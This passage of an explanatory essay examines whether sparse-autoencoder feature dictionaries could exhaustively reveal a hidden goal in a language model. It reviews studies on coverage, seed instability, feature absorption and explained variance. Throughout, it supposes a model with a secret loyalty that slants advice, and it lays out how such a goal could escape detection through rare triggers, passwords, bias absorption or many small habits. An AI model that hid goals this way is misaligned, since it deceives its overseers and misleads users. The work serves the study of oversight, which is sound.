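A developer could try to train a model without superposition. Elhage and colleagues did this easily in toy networks by penalizing the size of the activations, but the networks then performed worse. They expect the loss in performance to be large for a language model with a fixed number of neurons. A developer could instead train a normal model and look for the feature directions afterwards, as sparse autoencoders do. This doesn't affect the model's performance, but it doesn't guarantee finding every feature. Templeton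 and colleagues suspected that Claude 3 Sonnet had orders of magnitude more features than their largest sparse autoencoder.

It is also unclear what should count as one entry. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three features for colour (red, blue and green) and three for shape (circle, triangle and square). A dictionary with six entries would describe it fully. A larger dictionary might instead learn nine entries, one for each combination, such as "red circle". With a hundred colours and a hundred shapes, the two dictionaries would have 200 and 10,000 entries. At the extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every activation in its training data. It would reconstruct all of them perfectly but explain nothing about how the network works. Researchers therefore can't assume that larger dictionaries get steadily closer to a single correct list.

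A definition of "feature" could settle which list is right. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and wrote their paper with one of them in mind, which identifies features with the neurons of a sufficiently large model. This definition is hard to apply to the model being examined because it refers to a different model, which may not exist. Elhage and colleagues were not very attached to it and thought it important not to settle on a definition too early.

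There is at least a limit on how many features a layer can hold. Elhage and colleagues derive it for their toy networks from compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that studies how to recover a long list of mostly zero values from a few measurements. If a layer has *m* dimensions and stores *n* features, each active with probability *p*, then

*m* ≥ *c* × *n* × *p* × log(1/*p*)

for some constant *c*. For a given level of rarity, the maximum number of features grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. But it also grows quickly as features become rarer. If features are active on one token in a million instead of one in a thousand, the limit is 500 times higher. Elhage and colleagues hope that this steep rise comes from the methods of proof and not from anything in the networks. Language models do seem to have very rare features. They know about some people with only a modest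 public presence, including several of the paper's own authors, who presumably come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens.

Even if someone produced a complete list of features, it would be hard to show that it was complete. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, point out that researchers know little about which features a realistic model has, so it is hard to measure how well a sparse autoencoder works. They choose a specific task, build a dictionary for it from concepts already known to be relevant, and compare the autoencoder with that dictionary. The comparison can show that the autoencoder missed a concept the researchers had in mind, but it can't detect the absence of concepts nobody thought of, which checking every feature was supposed to find.

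### Understanding one feature at a time

A reviewer who reads feature labels one by one assumes that each feature has a single meaning that a person can grasp. Even for everyday concepts, it is hard to decide what counts as a single meaning. "Dog" could be one concept or a collection of breeds, or the general concept and the breeds could each have their own features.

Some useful variables may not correspond to anything in the text. For example, a program that repeats an operation usually keeps a count of the repetitions to determine when to stop. A network might have a direction for a similar count. The texts that activate it most strongly would have no obvious theme, so a language model used to label the feature might mislabel it as noise. To correct the label, someone would have to understand the procedure that uses the count.

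A correct label may also leave out what matters. A feature labelled "Arabic" might detect only Arabic letters, or it might respond to grammar as well. A feature for a particular country might help a model answer geography questions in one circuit and bias its policy advice in another. The label would be accurate in both circuits, but a reviewer would learn about the second use only by following the feature's connections.

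Looking at concepts in isolation can also cause false alarms. Olah gives the example of an image network with a dog-head detector. The layer before the detector has separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe trained on that earlier layer will predict dog heads very accurately, even though the layer may not have a feature for them. A probe for malicious planning could likewise succeed by combining several innocent features.

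At one minute per feature, a person would need about 280 years of full-time work to check 34 million features in a single layer. Olah recognises that there may be too many features to understand and hopes that they form families. Some language models, for instance, seem to have neurons that each respond to a particular token in a particular language. Someone who understands that pattern understands the whole group, just as a person can understand a database without reading every record. But a reviewer who relies on the pattern and skips individual members is no longer checking every feature.

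AI systems already write most of the labels and could also do the checking. Olah thinks this may be necessary, but he worries about relying on one AI system to judge the safety of another. The workarounds he can imagine would probably make interpretability fail in the same cases as other safety methods.

Researchers could make the job smaller by studying a model only on one narrow kind of text, where fewer features are active and they interfere with each other less. Elhage and colleagues do not think this would be enough for safety claims, which have to hold for all kinds of text, including kinds absent from the training data.

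### How harmless parts can add up

Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet the program contained no explicit statement that the queen should come out early. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes several ways this could happen.

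In one of them, the program considers its pieces in order of value, starting with the least valuable, and moves on to the next only if it finds no acceptable move. This should stop it from bringing the queen out early. But the programmer wrote the rule for scoring moves for the later stages of the game, and it favours aggressive moves. Few moves are aggressive in the opening, so the program rejects one piece after another until it gets to the queen. Each rule is sensible by itself, so an inspector who looked at them separately would approve both, even though together they bring the queen out early.

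Features can combine in a neural network too. Suppose that *a*, *b* and *c* are the strengths of three features, which stand for trade policy, a reader who works in government, and a request for advice. Each is either 0 or 1. A unit in a later layer computes

ReLU(*a* + *b* + *c* − 2)

The unit's output is 1 when all three features are active and 0 otherwise. If the unit makes the model recommend whatever favours a certain country, three harmless features have produced a harmful effect. A defender of enumeration can answer that the unit's output is itself a feature, so a complete list of features from every layer would include it. That is true, and a reviewer who looked at the effects of this feature might become suspicious.

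That answer doesn't help if no single unit combines the influences. Suppose the model has 200 small habits, each of which multiplies the odds of a favourable remark about the country by 1.01. If the probability of such a remark starts at 10%, one habit raises it to 10.1%, which hardly anyone would notice. Together, the 200 habits multiply the odds by about 7.3, which raises the probability to 45%. The model need not have any feature that represents this total.

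### Which goals would appear on a list

A secret loyalty to a country could take several forms, and a complete list of features would reveal some of them better than others.

If the model had an explicit objective, some direction would represent the country's interests as something to promote and would influence the model's choice of words. Enumeration is best suited to finding this kind of goal. A reviewer would still have to distinguish that direction from the many others that represent the country or the idea of loyalty, probably by looking at its effects as well as its label.

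The loyalty might instead consist of the 200 habits, such as playing down criticism in one kind of summary and preferring friendly sources in another. The list would then contain the features that trigger these habits, like "news summary" or "choice of source", and none of them would look like a loyalty.

A goal might also form only in certain contexts. Cummins imagines a chess program with the rule that, under certain conditions, it should adopt the goal of bringing out its highest-rated piece. In the opening this happens to be the queen. The program then explicitly represents the goal "bring out the queen", but only once the game is under way. Similarly, a language model might generally tend to adopt the aims of whichever institution it appears to be working for. If it were deployed in a ministry of the country in question, it would become loyal to that country. The list might contain a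 feature for institutional aims and another for the country, but not the combination. To see the loyalty form, researchers would have to run the model in that setting, so they would again have to guess the trigger.

In another of Cummins's examples, the goal is partly outside the system. A chess program has poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, and good opponents respond in ways that force the queen out to protect the knights. Nothing in the program concerns the queen. Cummins compares this to directions such as "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon". Someone with only the directions needs a map or a walk to work out where the house is. If a model always tells its readers what they want to hear, its effect in the ministry would depend on who works there, so someone who studied only the model could not predict it.

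Some of these cases may not deserve to be called goals. Cummins says that we should not describe a program as believing a rule when it merely executes the rule without representing it. He compares such a program to a rubber band, which stretches when someone pulls it but doesn't know that it should. Dennett is more willing to describe a system as having beliefs and goals whenever this makes its behaviour predictable. Animals, for example, have separate drives, such as hunger and fear, that together tend to leave them with as many descendants as possible, and many people talk as if animals were trying to achieve this.

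If a goal has to be an explicit representation, a complete list of features could show that a model has no hidden goals. But the model could still have the 200 habits, and its users would still get slanted advice. If a goal is a pattern in behaviour, as Dennett thinks, the habits together count as a goal, which may not appear on the list. A developer who wants to know what the model will do has to worry about the habits under either definition.

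### Whether planning needs an explicit goal

Defenders of enumeration can reasonably reply that the most worrying hidden goals require planning. A model that pursued an aim for weeks, and found ways around obstacles it had never met in training, could hardly rely on fixed habits. It would have to compare its options by how well they served the aim, so something inside it would have to carry information about the aim.

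Cummins's comparison of experts and novices supports this. An expert in repairing appliances follows the rule "if the appliance doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in". A novice has the goal of starting the appliance and the belief that it won't start if it is unplugged, and has to work out from these that the plug needs checking. The expert is faster, but the novice can combine the same goal with other beliefs to work out steps that no rule covers. Habits are like the expert's rules, so a model that had only habits would probably cope badly when its usual methods stopped working. Researchers have also found that small networks trained on mazes and puzzle games have activations that encode a target or a planned route, so networks can at least represent goals explicitly.

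Some systems do fairly well without explicit goals. Spitzer discusses Rodney Brooks's mobile robots, which had several layers of control that each responded directly to the world. They handled ordinary rooms better than earlier robots, which first built an internal model and then reasoned about it. Brooks concluded that a robot can behave intelligently without explicitly representing its own intentions. But he was aiming for the intelligence of an insect, and his results provide little evidence about plans that last for weeks.

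Even if long-range planning requires some explicit representation, that representation may not identify the goal. A chess program that searches many moves ahead computes an explicit score for each position it considers and chooses the move that leads to the best scores. But the reasons one move is better may exist only in the search as a whole, spread over thousands of positions. A language model that plans might likewise have a feature for how well things are going. A harmless model would need one too, and a reviewer could not tell from the feature's label which outcomes the model scores highly.

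The representation also doesn't have to be a single direction, have a meaning that a person would recognise, or exist when the model isn't planning. It might be in the activations only briefly, because a language model working on a long task can write its plan down as text and read it again later. A monitor that reads the text might then find the goal more easily than someone with a list of features.

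So the reply makes it less likely that a very capable schemer could consist only of habits, but it does not establish that the schemer's goal would be a feature. It also doesn't apply to harmful behaviour that needs no planning, such as slanted advice, which a model could give one answer at a time.

### The aim in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still builds and interprets large sets of features, but often for purposes that don't require a complete list. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build a "global feature map" of a language model and how to use features to steer its behaviour. Such a map can be useful even with gaps, as long as readers don't treat an empty area as proof that nothing is there.

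In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) come closer to the original aim, since they want a detailed picture of the features that bear on safety. They say that safety concepts are rare in ordinary text and that explaining features in detail is prohibitively expensive. Their framework therefore tries to identify the autoencoders most likely to contain such features and focuses on interpreting those. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but researchers must decide in advance which subjects are relevant to safety, and they would probably not include a habit of choosing friendly sources when summarising the news.

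Neel Nanda, who worked on the feature map and on the evaluation with Makelov and Lange, no longer expects interpretability to rule out deception with high reliability, as he argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Other researchers who work on sparse autoencoders reject enumerative safety because they doubt the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. They still look for features because the weak form is enough for finding examples of worrying behaviour. Researchers may find an explicit dangerous goal in one model and respond to it, even if other models have goals that no list of features would show.

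## Features that the dictionary never learned

Even if a model represents its hidden goal as a feature, researchers will miss it if the dictionary they search doesn't contain that feature. A dictionary's *coverage* is the share of the model's features that it contains. Nobody can calculate coverage for a real language model, because nobody has the full list of its features. But researchers can choose concepts that the model has clearly learned and check how many of them have a feature in the dictionary.

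### The London boroughs

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues tested whether their dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had features for specific concepts. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five features most active on the last token, and had Sonnet write a label for each. A human rater then judged whether any label picked out the concept. A label about mid-20th-century physicists did not count if it mentioned Feynman only as an example, but it just passed if it said "especially" Feynman.

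Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. Yet the largest dictionary, with 34 million features, had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. About 65% of its features were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million live features.

If a hidden goal were as likely as a London borough to have a feature, and nothing else could go wrong with the search, a null result would lower the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to 4.3%. But some concepts are much more likely than others to have a feature, so the boroughs may be a poor guide to goals.

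To find out why the autoencoder learned features for some concepts and not others, Templeton and colleagues examined 100 to 200 concepts in each of four groups: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with unambiguous one-word names and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the autoencoder's training data. Elements whose names appeared often nearly always had a feature, but those whose names were rare or absent did not.

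Across all four groups and all three dictionaries, a concept had a roughly even chance of having a feature when it appeared slightly less than once per N tokens, where N is the dictionary's number of live features. That is slightly less than once in 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary, and slightly less than once in a million for the smallest, which had about 1 million live features.

It isn't clear why frequency matters so much. The autoencoder's training text was very similar to the text Sonnet learnt from, so the same words were rare in both. The autoencoder may have had too few examples to learn the feature, or Sonnet may have had too few to form one.

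### A goal that is rarely active

Suppose a model's hidden goal becomes active only in a situation that arises once in a billion tokens. In an assistant that processes a trillion tokens a day, this would still happen about a thousand times a day. By the rule above, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to have a reasonable chance of including the goal, some 80 times as many as the largest dictionary for Sonnet had. If 65% of the features were again dead, the dictionary would need nearly 3 billion in total.

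An autoencoder with 80 times as many features would also need more training data. Templeton and colleagues point out that if an autoencoder has to process a certain number of examples of each feature, the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of features. Training compute is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so 80 times the features and 80 times the data would take about 6,400 times as much compute.

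Templeton and colleagues suspected that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, even in the one layer they studied. They did not estimate the computing power needed to find the rest, but they expected that extracting every feature from every layer with their methods would take much more than training the model had taken, which they called untenable.

In July 2024, Olah used the phrase "dark matter" for rare features that researchers have not managed to extract. Engels and colleagues use the same phrase for the variance that an autoencoder leaves unexplained, which is different. A feature that is active on one token in a billion barely affects the average reconstruction error, so an autoencoder could explain nearly all the variance and still lack that feature.

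The threshold may be too pessimistic for some goals. It comes from the names of ordinary things, and a goal might change the activation much more than these names do. Because the training loss squares the reconstruction error, learning a feature that is twice as strong reduces the loss four times as much each time the feature is active. An autoencoder might therefore learn a strong but rare feature sooner than the threshold suggests.

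A concept without its own feature may also be represented by a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent with one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State. A hidden goal might similarly appear only as a combination of features that each look harmless, so someone reading the labels one by one would miss it.

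The threshold could also be too optimistic, because it applies only if the training text includes the situation at all. If a model acts on its goal only when it reads a particular password, and the password isn't in the autoencoder's training data, a dictionary of any size will lack a feature for the goal.

### A goal that is always active

A dictionary could also miss a goal that is active on every token. Suppose a layer computes two numbers, and without the goal its activations would vary around a background of (0, 1). The goal adds (0.5, 0) to every activation. The autoencoder could represent this with a feature that points along (1, 0) and is always active at a strength of 0.5. With λ at 0.6, as in the earlier example, that feature would add 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the loss on every token.

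But the autoencoder can avoid this penalty by changing its bias, which is not penalized, from (0, 1) to (0.5, 1). The reconstruction is just as good, and the dictionary contains no feature for the goal. A TopK autoencoder has no such penalty, but an always-active feature would take up one of its *K* places on every token, so this autoencoder also does better by using the bias. The unexplained variance would not reveal the goal either, because it measures variation around the average, and the goal has become part of the average.

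Researchers could look for such a goal by comparing the model's average activation with that of an earlier version, but the difference might be hard to interpret because it would include everything else that had changed in training, such as the model's tone. A dictionary for a later layer might reveal more. A constant vector can't by itself make the model treat one country differently from another, so later layers have to combine it with information about the text. Because the result varies from token to token, an autoencoder could learn features for it.

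If a goal is active on many tokens, but not all, the dictionary could learn a feature for it and then lose that feature when the training method changes. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that two common types of autoencoder learn some features that are active on more than 10% of tokens and that people often cannot interpret. They changed the penalty used in training, which removed most of these features but made reconstruction slightly worse. A reader objected that the frequent features might reflect something real in the model, which the new penalty would split into misleading pieces. The researchers agreed that this was plausible and said they were offering the method as an idea, not claiming it was better.

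### What text the autoencoder learns from

Anthropic trained the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet on ordinary documents, which included none of the human-assistant conversations it uses to turn a language model into Claude. A goal that the model has only when it acts as an assistant might never be active on such data.

Some features carry over from one kind of text to another. Templeton and colleagues found several that were active in a wide range of conversations with Claude, including one that seemed to represent dialogue and the idea of an assistant. When they set this feature to a negative value, the model answered more like a human. The autoencoder had presumably learnt it from dialogue in stories, interviews and forum posts. Some features were also active on images, although the autoencoder had learnt only from text. A goal that resembles something in ordinary documents might therefore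 have a feature that is also active in chat.

Training the autoencoder only on conversations would not solve the problem. A goal that is active throughout every conversation would be constant in that data, so the autoencoder's bias could represent it without any feature. If the training data also included documents, the goal would be active in only part of the data, and the autoencoder could learn a feature for it. But that feature would be active on exactly the conversations, so someone inspecting it would probably label it "chat format".

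More recently, researchers have trained dictionaries on text about particular dangers. For *Safe-SAIL*, Weng and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open chat model, using questions and answers about politics, pornography, violence and terrorism. They produced explanations for 1,758 features related to these subjects.

The threshold rule suggests why this should help. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens of ordinary text might appear once in 100,000 tokens of specialised text. A dictionary with about 100,000 live features would then have an even chance of including it. But deception was not one of the four subjects, and even texts about deception might not include the situation in which a particular model deceives.

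Weng and colleagues also found that the number of relevant features depends heavily on how many may be active at once. They trained dictionaries of 20,480 features on the same part of the model and varied *K*:

| Features active per token (*K*) | Reconstruction error | Features found for the four subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
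| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The last autoencoder rebuilt the activations almost perfectly, yet a search of its dictionary for these subjects would have found nothing. The dictionary with *K* set to 200 shows that the same model did represent them. Someone who chose a dictionary by reconstruction error alone would have picked the worst one for this search.

### Different dictionaries from the same activations

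An autoencoder's weights start at random values determined by a number called the seed. If autoencoders found the true list of a model's features, the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changing only the seed.

Paulo and Belrose compared features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. An algorithm paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize the overall similarity of the pairs, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. The researchers counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

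For Pythia 160M, a small open model, two dictionaries of about 32,000 features each shared only 42% of their features. For the larger Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,000 features shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each one had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features were hard to interpret, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted quite well where it would be active. Its closest match in the other dictionary responded to fragments of longer words. A researcher who had trained only that dictionary might have concluded that the model had no feature for those citations.

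Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations but should not be treated as a complete list of the features a model uses. But the amount of disagreement depends on the type of autoencoder. Autoencoders with the ReLU and penalty described earlier agreed more than TopK autoencoders did, and previous studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries found that more than 90% of features matched.

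Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, an older open model, and found that a feature in one dictionary reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the others. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, perhaps because the dictionaries were smaller and features were matched by decoder direction alone.

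About half of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The unstable features were active less often, and many responded to superficial patterns such as punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their being active less often.

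The unstable features also seemed to occupy much the same region of activation space in every dictionary. This might happen because different sets of directions can describe the same surface. For example, one surveyor could locate every point on a flat map using north and east, and another could do so using north-east and south-east. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with synthetic data by confining 20 of 100 features to a plane. Autoencoders found the other 80 reliably, but found different directions in the plane each time.

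On this account, a feature that is missing from one dictionary may be there in another form. This is somewhat reassuring for a researcher who works with the whole region, but less so for one who reads labels, because the direction that represents the goal may have been split among several features with other meanings. Unstable features have little effect on average performance, but that is weak evidence that they don't matter here, because a goal that is active on one token in a million would also have little effect on the average.

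A developer could train several dictionaries and search them all. If a feature has a 5% chance of appearing in each, the chance that at least one of 20 dictionaries includes it is 64%, and reaching 99% takes about 90 dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pool the features from many dictionaries and build a new dictionary from the ones that recur most often. The new dictionary is more reproducible and explains about as much variance, but it would be wiser in a search to keep the features that appeared only once.

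More training data reduces the disagreement but doesn't eliminate it. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

The disagreement is much worse when dictionaries are trained on too little data, and the usual measures may not detect it. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5 million, 25 million and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. Even with 5 million tokens, the reconstructions preserved a model's predictions nearly as well as those from the largest dictionary. But for one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched features in the largest dictionary, compared with 29% of those learned from 50 million.

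### Features that absorb one another

Sometimes a dictionary contains the right feature, but the feature is inactive in some cases where it should be active. Paulo and Belrose describe an example from Chanin and colleagues (2024), in which a dictionary has a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for the word "lion". Both apply to "lion", but only the specific one is active. This is called *feature absorption*.

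The sparsity penalty can cause a specific feature to absorb a general one. Suppose the general feature, "starts with L", points along (1, 0), the specific feature, "lion", points along (0, 1), and the word "lion" has the activation (1, 1). With both features active at strength 1, the total strength is 2. If the "lion" feature's direction turns to (0.71, 0.71), it can rebuild the same activation alone at a strength of 1.41, which makes the penalty smaller. The "lion" feature now also carries the information that the word starts with L.

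A feature for a hidden goal could be absorbed in the same way. Suppose a model favours a country whenever it discusses trade, defence or energy. The dictionary might have a general feature for favouring the country, but more specific features, such as "energy policy in this country", might absorb it on those topics. Someone who tested the model on energy policy would see only the specific feature, which looks like ordinary knowledge. In an extreme case, specific features might absorb the goal everywhere, leaving no general feature to find.

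Ghosh and colleagues found that more training data doesn't consistently reduce absorption. Dictionaries trained on less data often had less absorption than the one trained on 500 million tokens. Changing the dictionary's design may help more. Smith and colleagues thought that *Matryoshka* autoencoders, which organise features in a hierarchy, were substantial progress on the problem.

### Recovering features that researchers planted

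With synthetic data, researchers know every feature and can directly measure how many of them a dictionary learns. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features. They generated each artificial activation by adding about 20 of these directions at varying strengths. They then trained four types of autoencoder, each with a dictionary of 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, so a perfect dictionary was possible.

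In one version, where all the features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, which shows that the activations held enough information to find them. The other three types, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, found only 3 of the 3,200 features at a cosine similarity above 0.8.

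In a more realistic version, the most common features were active in about one in 16 activations and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Matryoshka recovered slightly more of the moderately common features but missed some of the most common ones.

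The experiment confirms, with a known list of features, that an autoencoder can explain most of the variance while missing most of the features, and that it tends to miss the rare ones. It also shows that the type of autoencoder can matter a lot. These figures are not estimates of coverage for a language model, because real features are not random directions that occur independently of each other, and related concepts may be easier or harder to separate.

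Korznikov and colleagues then tested whether the usual measures could detect such a failure in real models. They compared ordinary autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with versions that had some weights fixed at random values or kept close to their starting values. The restricted versions scored about as well as the ordinary ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well labels predicted activity, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding a known concept with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact without disturbing others.

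The strongest of these comparisons is less damning than it sounds. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.02 with any given concept, and training could raise that to about 0.6 within this limit. A feature could therefore still become quite a good detector of a concept.

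Gerasimov and colleagues ran a different check, which autoencoders passed. They trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Labels for the resulting features could still score well, as Korznikov and colleagues would expect. But hardly any of the features reappeared with a different seed, whereas about half did for the trained GPT-2. This suggests that autoencoders find some structure that belongs to the trained model, even if good labels alone don't prove it.

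### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

Smith and colleagues tested whether autoencoders were good enough for a practical safety task. The task was to detect harmful intent, meaning that a user is asking a chat model for help with something harmful. They compared features from a dictionary with a linear probe fitted to the activations of Gemma 2 9B.

The training examples combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. Smith and colleagues disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. To test whether the detectors had learnt something general, they used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training examples.

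Each detector's score was how often it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts, so the model's activations carried the information needed to tell the two apart. In general, no single feature from the dictionary came near this score, and single features could not even fit the training examples. Combinations of up to 50 features did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but noticeably worse on new ones.

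The original dictionary was trained on web documents that DeepMind had formatted as user messages. Smith and colleagues suspected that it lacked features specific to conversations, so they trained it further on real exchanges with the model. This closed about half the gap with the linear probe. The training text was therefore part of the problem, but apparently not all of it.

Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations for the rest. Harmful intent may be a loose collection of many concepts, which even a perfect dictionary would not represent with a few features. The dictionary may represent the relevant concepts badly or lack some of them. It may also represent misleading patterns in the training examples just as well as the concepts that matter. They guessed that the answer was a mixture of these. Their findings, together with negative results from other groups, led the team to give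 research on autoencoders a lower priority, although it still found autoencoders useful for exploration. For instance, a feature for question marks had revealed that only the harmless examples in their data contained questions.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment doesn't test whether a dictionary is complete. Even if a dictionary contained every concept, he argued, a detector built from a few of its features might generalise no better than an ordinary probe. He thought the experiment tested whether detectors work better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the change of direction rested on many results besides this one. He still took the size of the gap as evidence that the dictionary had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a concept or because the autoencoder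 was poor.

Marks's objection applies well to detectors built from a few features, but less well to another of the team's results. Smith and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to the autoencoder's reconstruction, which includes everything the dictionary recovers from an activation. On new prompts, this probe scored about 0.05 lower than the probe on the original activations, or 0.04 lower after the further training on conversations. The reconstruction was therefore missing some information about harmful intent, whether or not a few features should have been enough to detect it.

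The poor results for single features also matter for interpreting a null result, whatever their cause. Someone who searched this dictionary for a feature that reliably marks harmful intent would not have found one, although a simple probe trained on thousands of labelled examples could detect harmful intent almost perfectly from the same activations.

Marks accepted that people who had seen autoencoders as a step towards enumerative safety had good reason to be disappointed. He had never counted on exhaustive interpretability, and thought that if the field was going to be useful at all, rough and partial results should already be useful. This is a reasonable standard for discoveries, since a feature that leads researchers to a real problem is valuable even if the dictionary lacks many others. But the missing features matter much more when researchers find nothing.

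## The part of the activations left unexplained

Researchers can't calculate an autoencoder's coverage, and the share of variance it leaves unexplained is a poor substitute, though it's easy to compute from a sample of text. Rare features hardly affect that share, so even a dictionary that explains 99.99% of the variance could miss hundreds of them.

### A large change on very few tokens

Suppose a model pursues a hidden goal on one token in a million, and on those tokens the goal accounts for a fifth of the activation's variance (its squared distance from the average activation). Later layers could easily detect a change that big.

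Suppose each token in a sample of 10 million contributes 1 unit of variance on average. The goal is active on about 10 tokens and contributes 0.2 units on each, so it accounts for 2 of the 10 million units. A dictionary that explains 99.99% of the variance leaves 1,000 units unexplained, so it could miss 500 such goals. Explained variance alone could rule out even one of them only if it exceeded 99.99998%. Korznikov and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in their tests with planted features.

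High explained variance is evidence that the unexplained part does not contain a goal that is active often. If the same goal were active on a tenth of all tokens, it would contribute 2% of the variance, and a dictionary that missed only 0.01% of the total variance must have rebuilt nearly all of the goal's contribution. Even then, the dictionary might have rebuilt it from several features with harmless labels.

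A low share of explained variance does not prove that features are missing either, because an autoencoder can understate the strength of the features it has found. If it gave every feature 90% of its true strength, it would leave 1% of the variance unexplained, and at 70% it would leave 9%. Engels and colleagues found that reconstructions from Gemma Scope, Google's public set of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, were about 10% shorter than the real activations.

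### When one direction dominates

The overall figure can also mislead about common features. In many models, a few of the numbers in an activation become extremely large on certain tokens, often regardless of the text's meaning. These *massive activations* affect attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, and can make a single direction account for most of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that this direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied.

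Call this share *w*. The unexplained variance *U* is then a weighted average:

*U* = *w* × *U*(dominant) + (1 − *w*) × *U*(rest)

Here *U*(dominant) is the share of the variance that the dictionary misses along the dominant direction, and *U*(rest) is the share it misses in all other directions. Delisle and Tan found that autoencoders reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so *U*(rest) is roughly *U* divided by (1 − *w*). If *w* is 99% and a dictionary misses 0.2% of the variance overall, it misses about 20% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

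The most extreme case was Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance in its activations but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. They were fairly small, with four features per dimension, and trained on only 5 million tokens, so better ones might miss less. But the formula applies to autoencoders of any size.

Some published dictionaries have the same problem. In Qwen Scope, a public set for Qwen models, the median dictionary's unexplained share was about 99 times as large outside the dominant direction as it was overall. When Delisle and Tan excluded the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme values, as Qwen Scope's developers had done in training, the two shares were nearly equal. The ratio was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and close to 1 for the original Gemma Scope. Developers who report explained variance could easily report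 it both overall and outside the dominant direction.

Dominant directions can also mislead searchers who don't have time to read every feature's label. They might start with the features whose removal most harms the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features ranked this way had no counterpart in a dictionary trained with a different seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. Many of the top features were pieces that the autoencoder used to rebuild the dominant direction, and these pieces differed between training runs.

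Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. The most important features then mostly reappear when training is repeated with other seeds. The error outside the dominant direction fell by 34% for Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% for the other models they tested, so most of the unexplained variance has some other cause.

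### Error that larger dictionaries do not remove

If the rest of the error came only from missing features, larger dictionaries should eventually remove it. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, tested how the error changes with size by training TopK autoencoders on models up to GPT-4. The error fell steadily as they added features, but a formula fitted the results much better if it included an amount of error that no increase in size would remove. For GPT-4, their estimate of this floor, as a share of the variance, was

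exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × ln *K*)

where *K* is the number of features active at once. With *K* at 32, the floor is about 20%, and raising *K* to 128 lowers it only to about 18%. This extrapolates far beyond any dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained. They had not expected a floor, and suggested that activations might contain random noise or some kind of structure other than sparse features.

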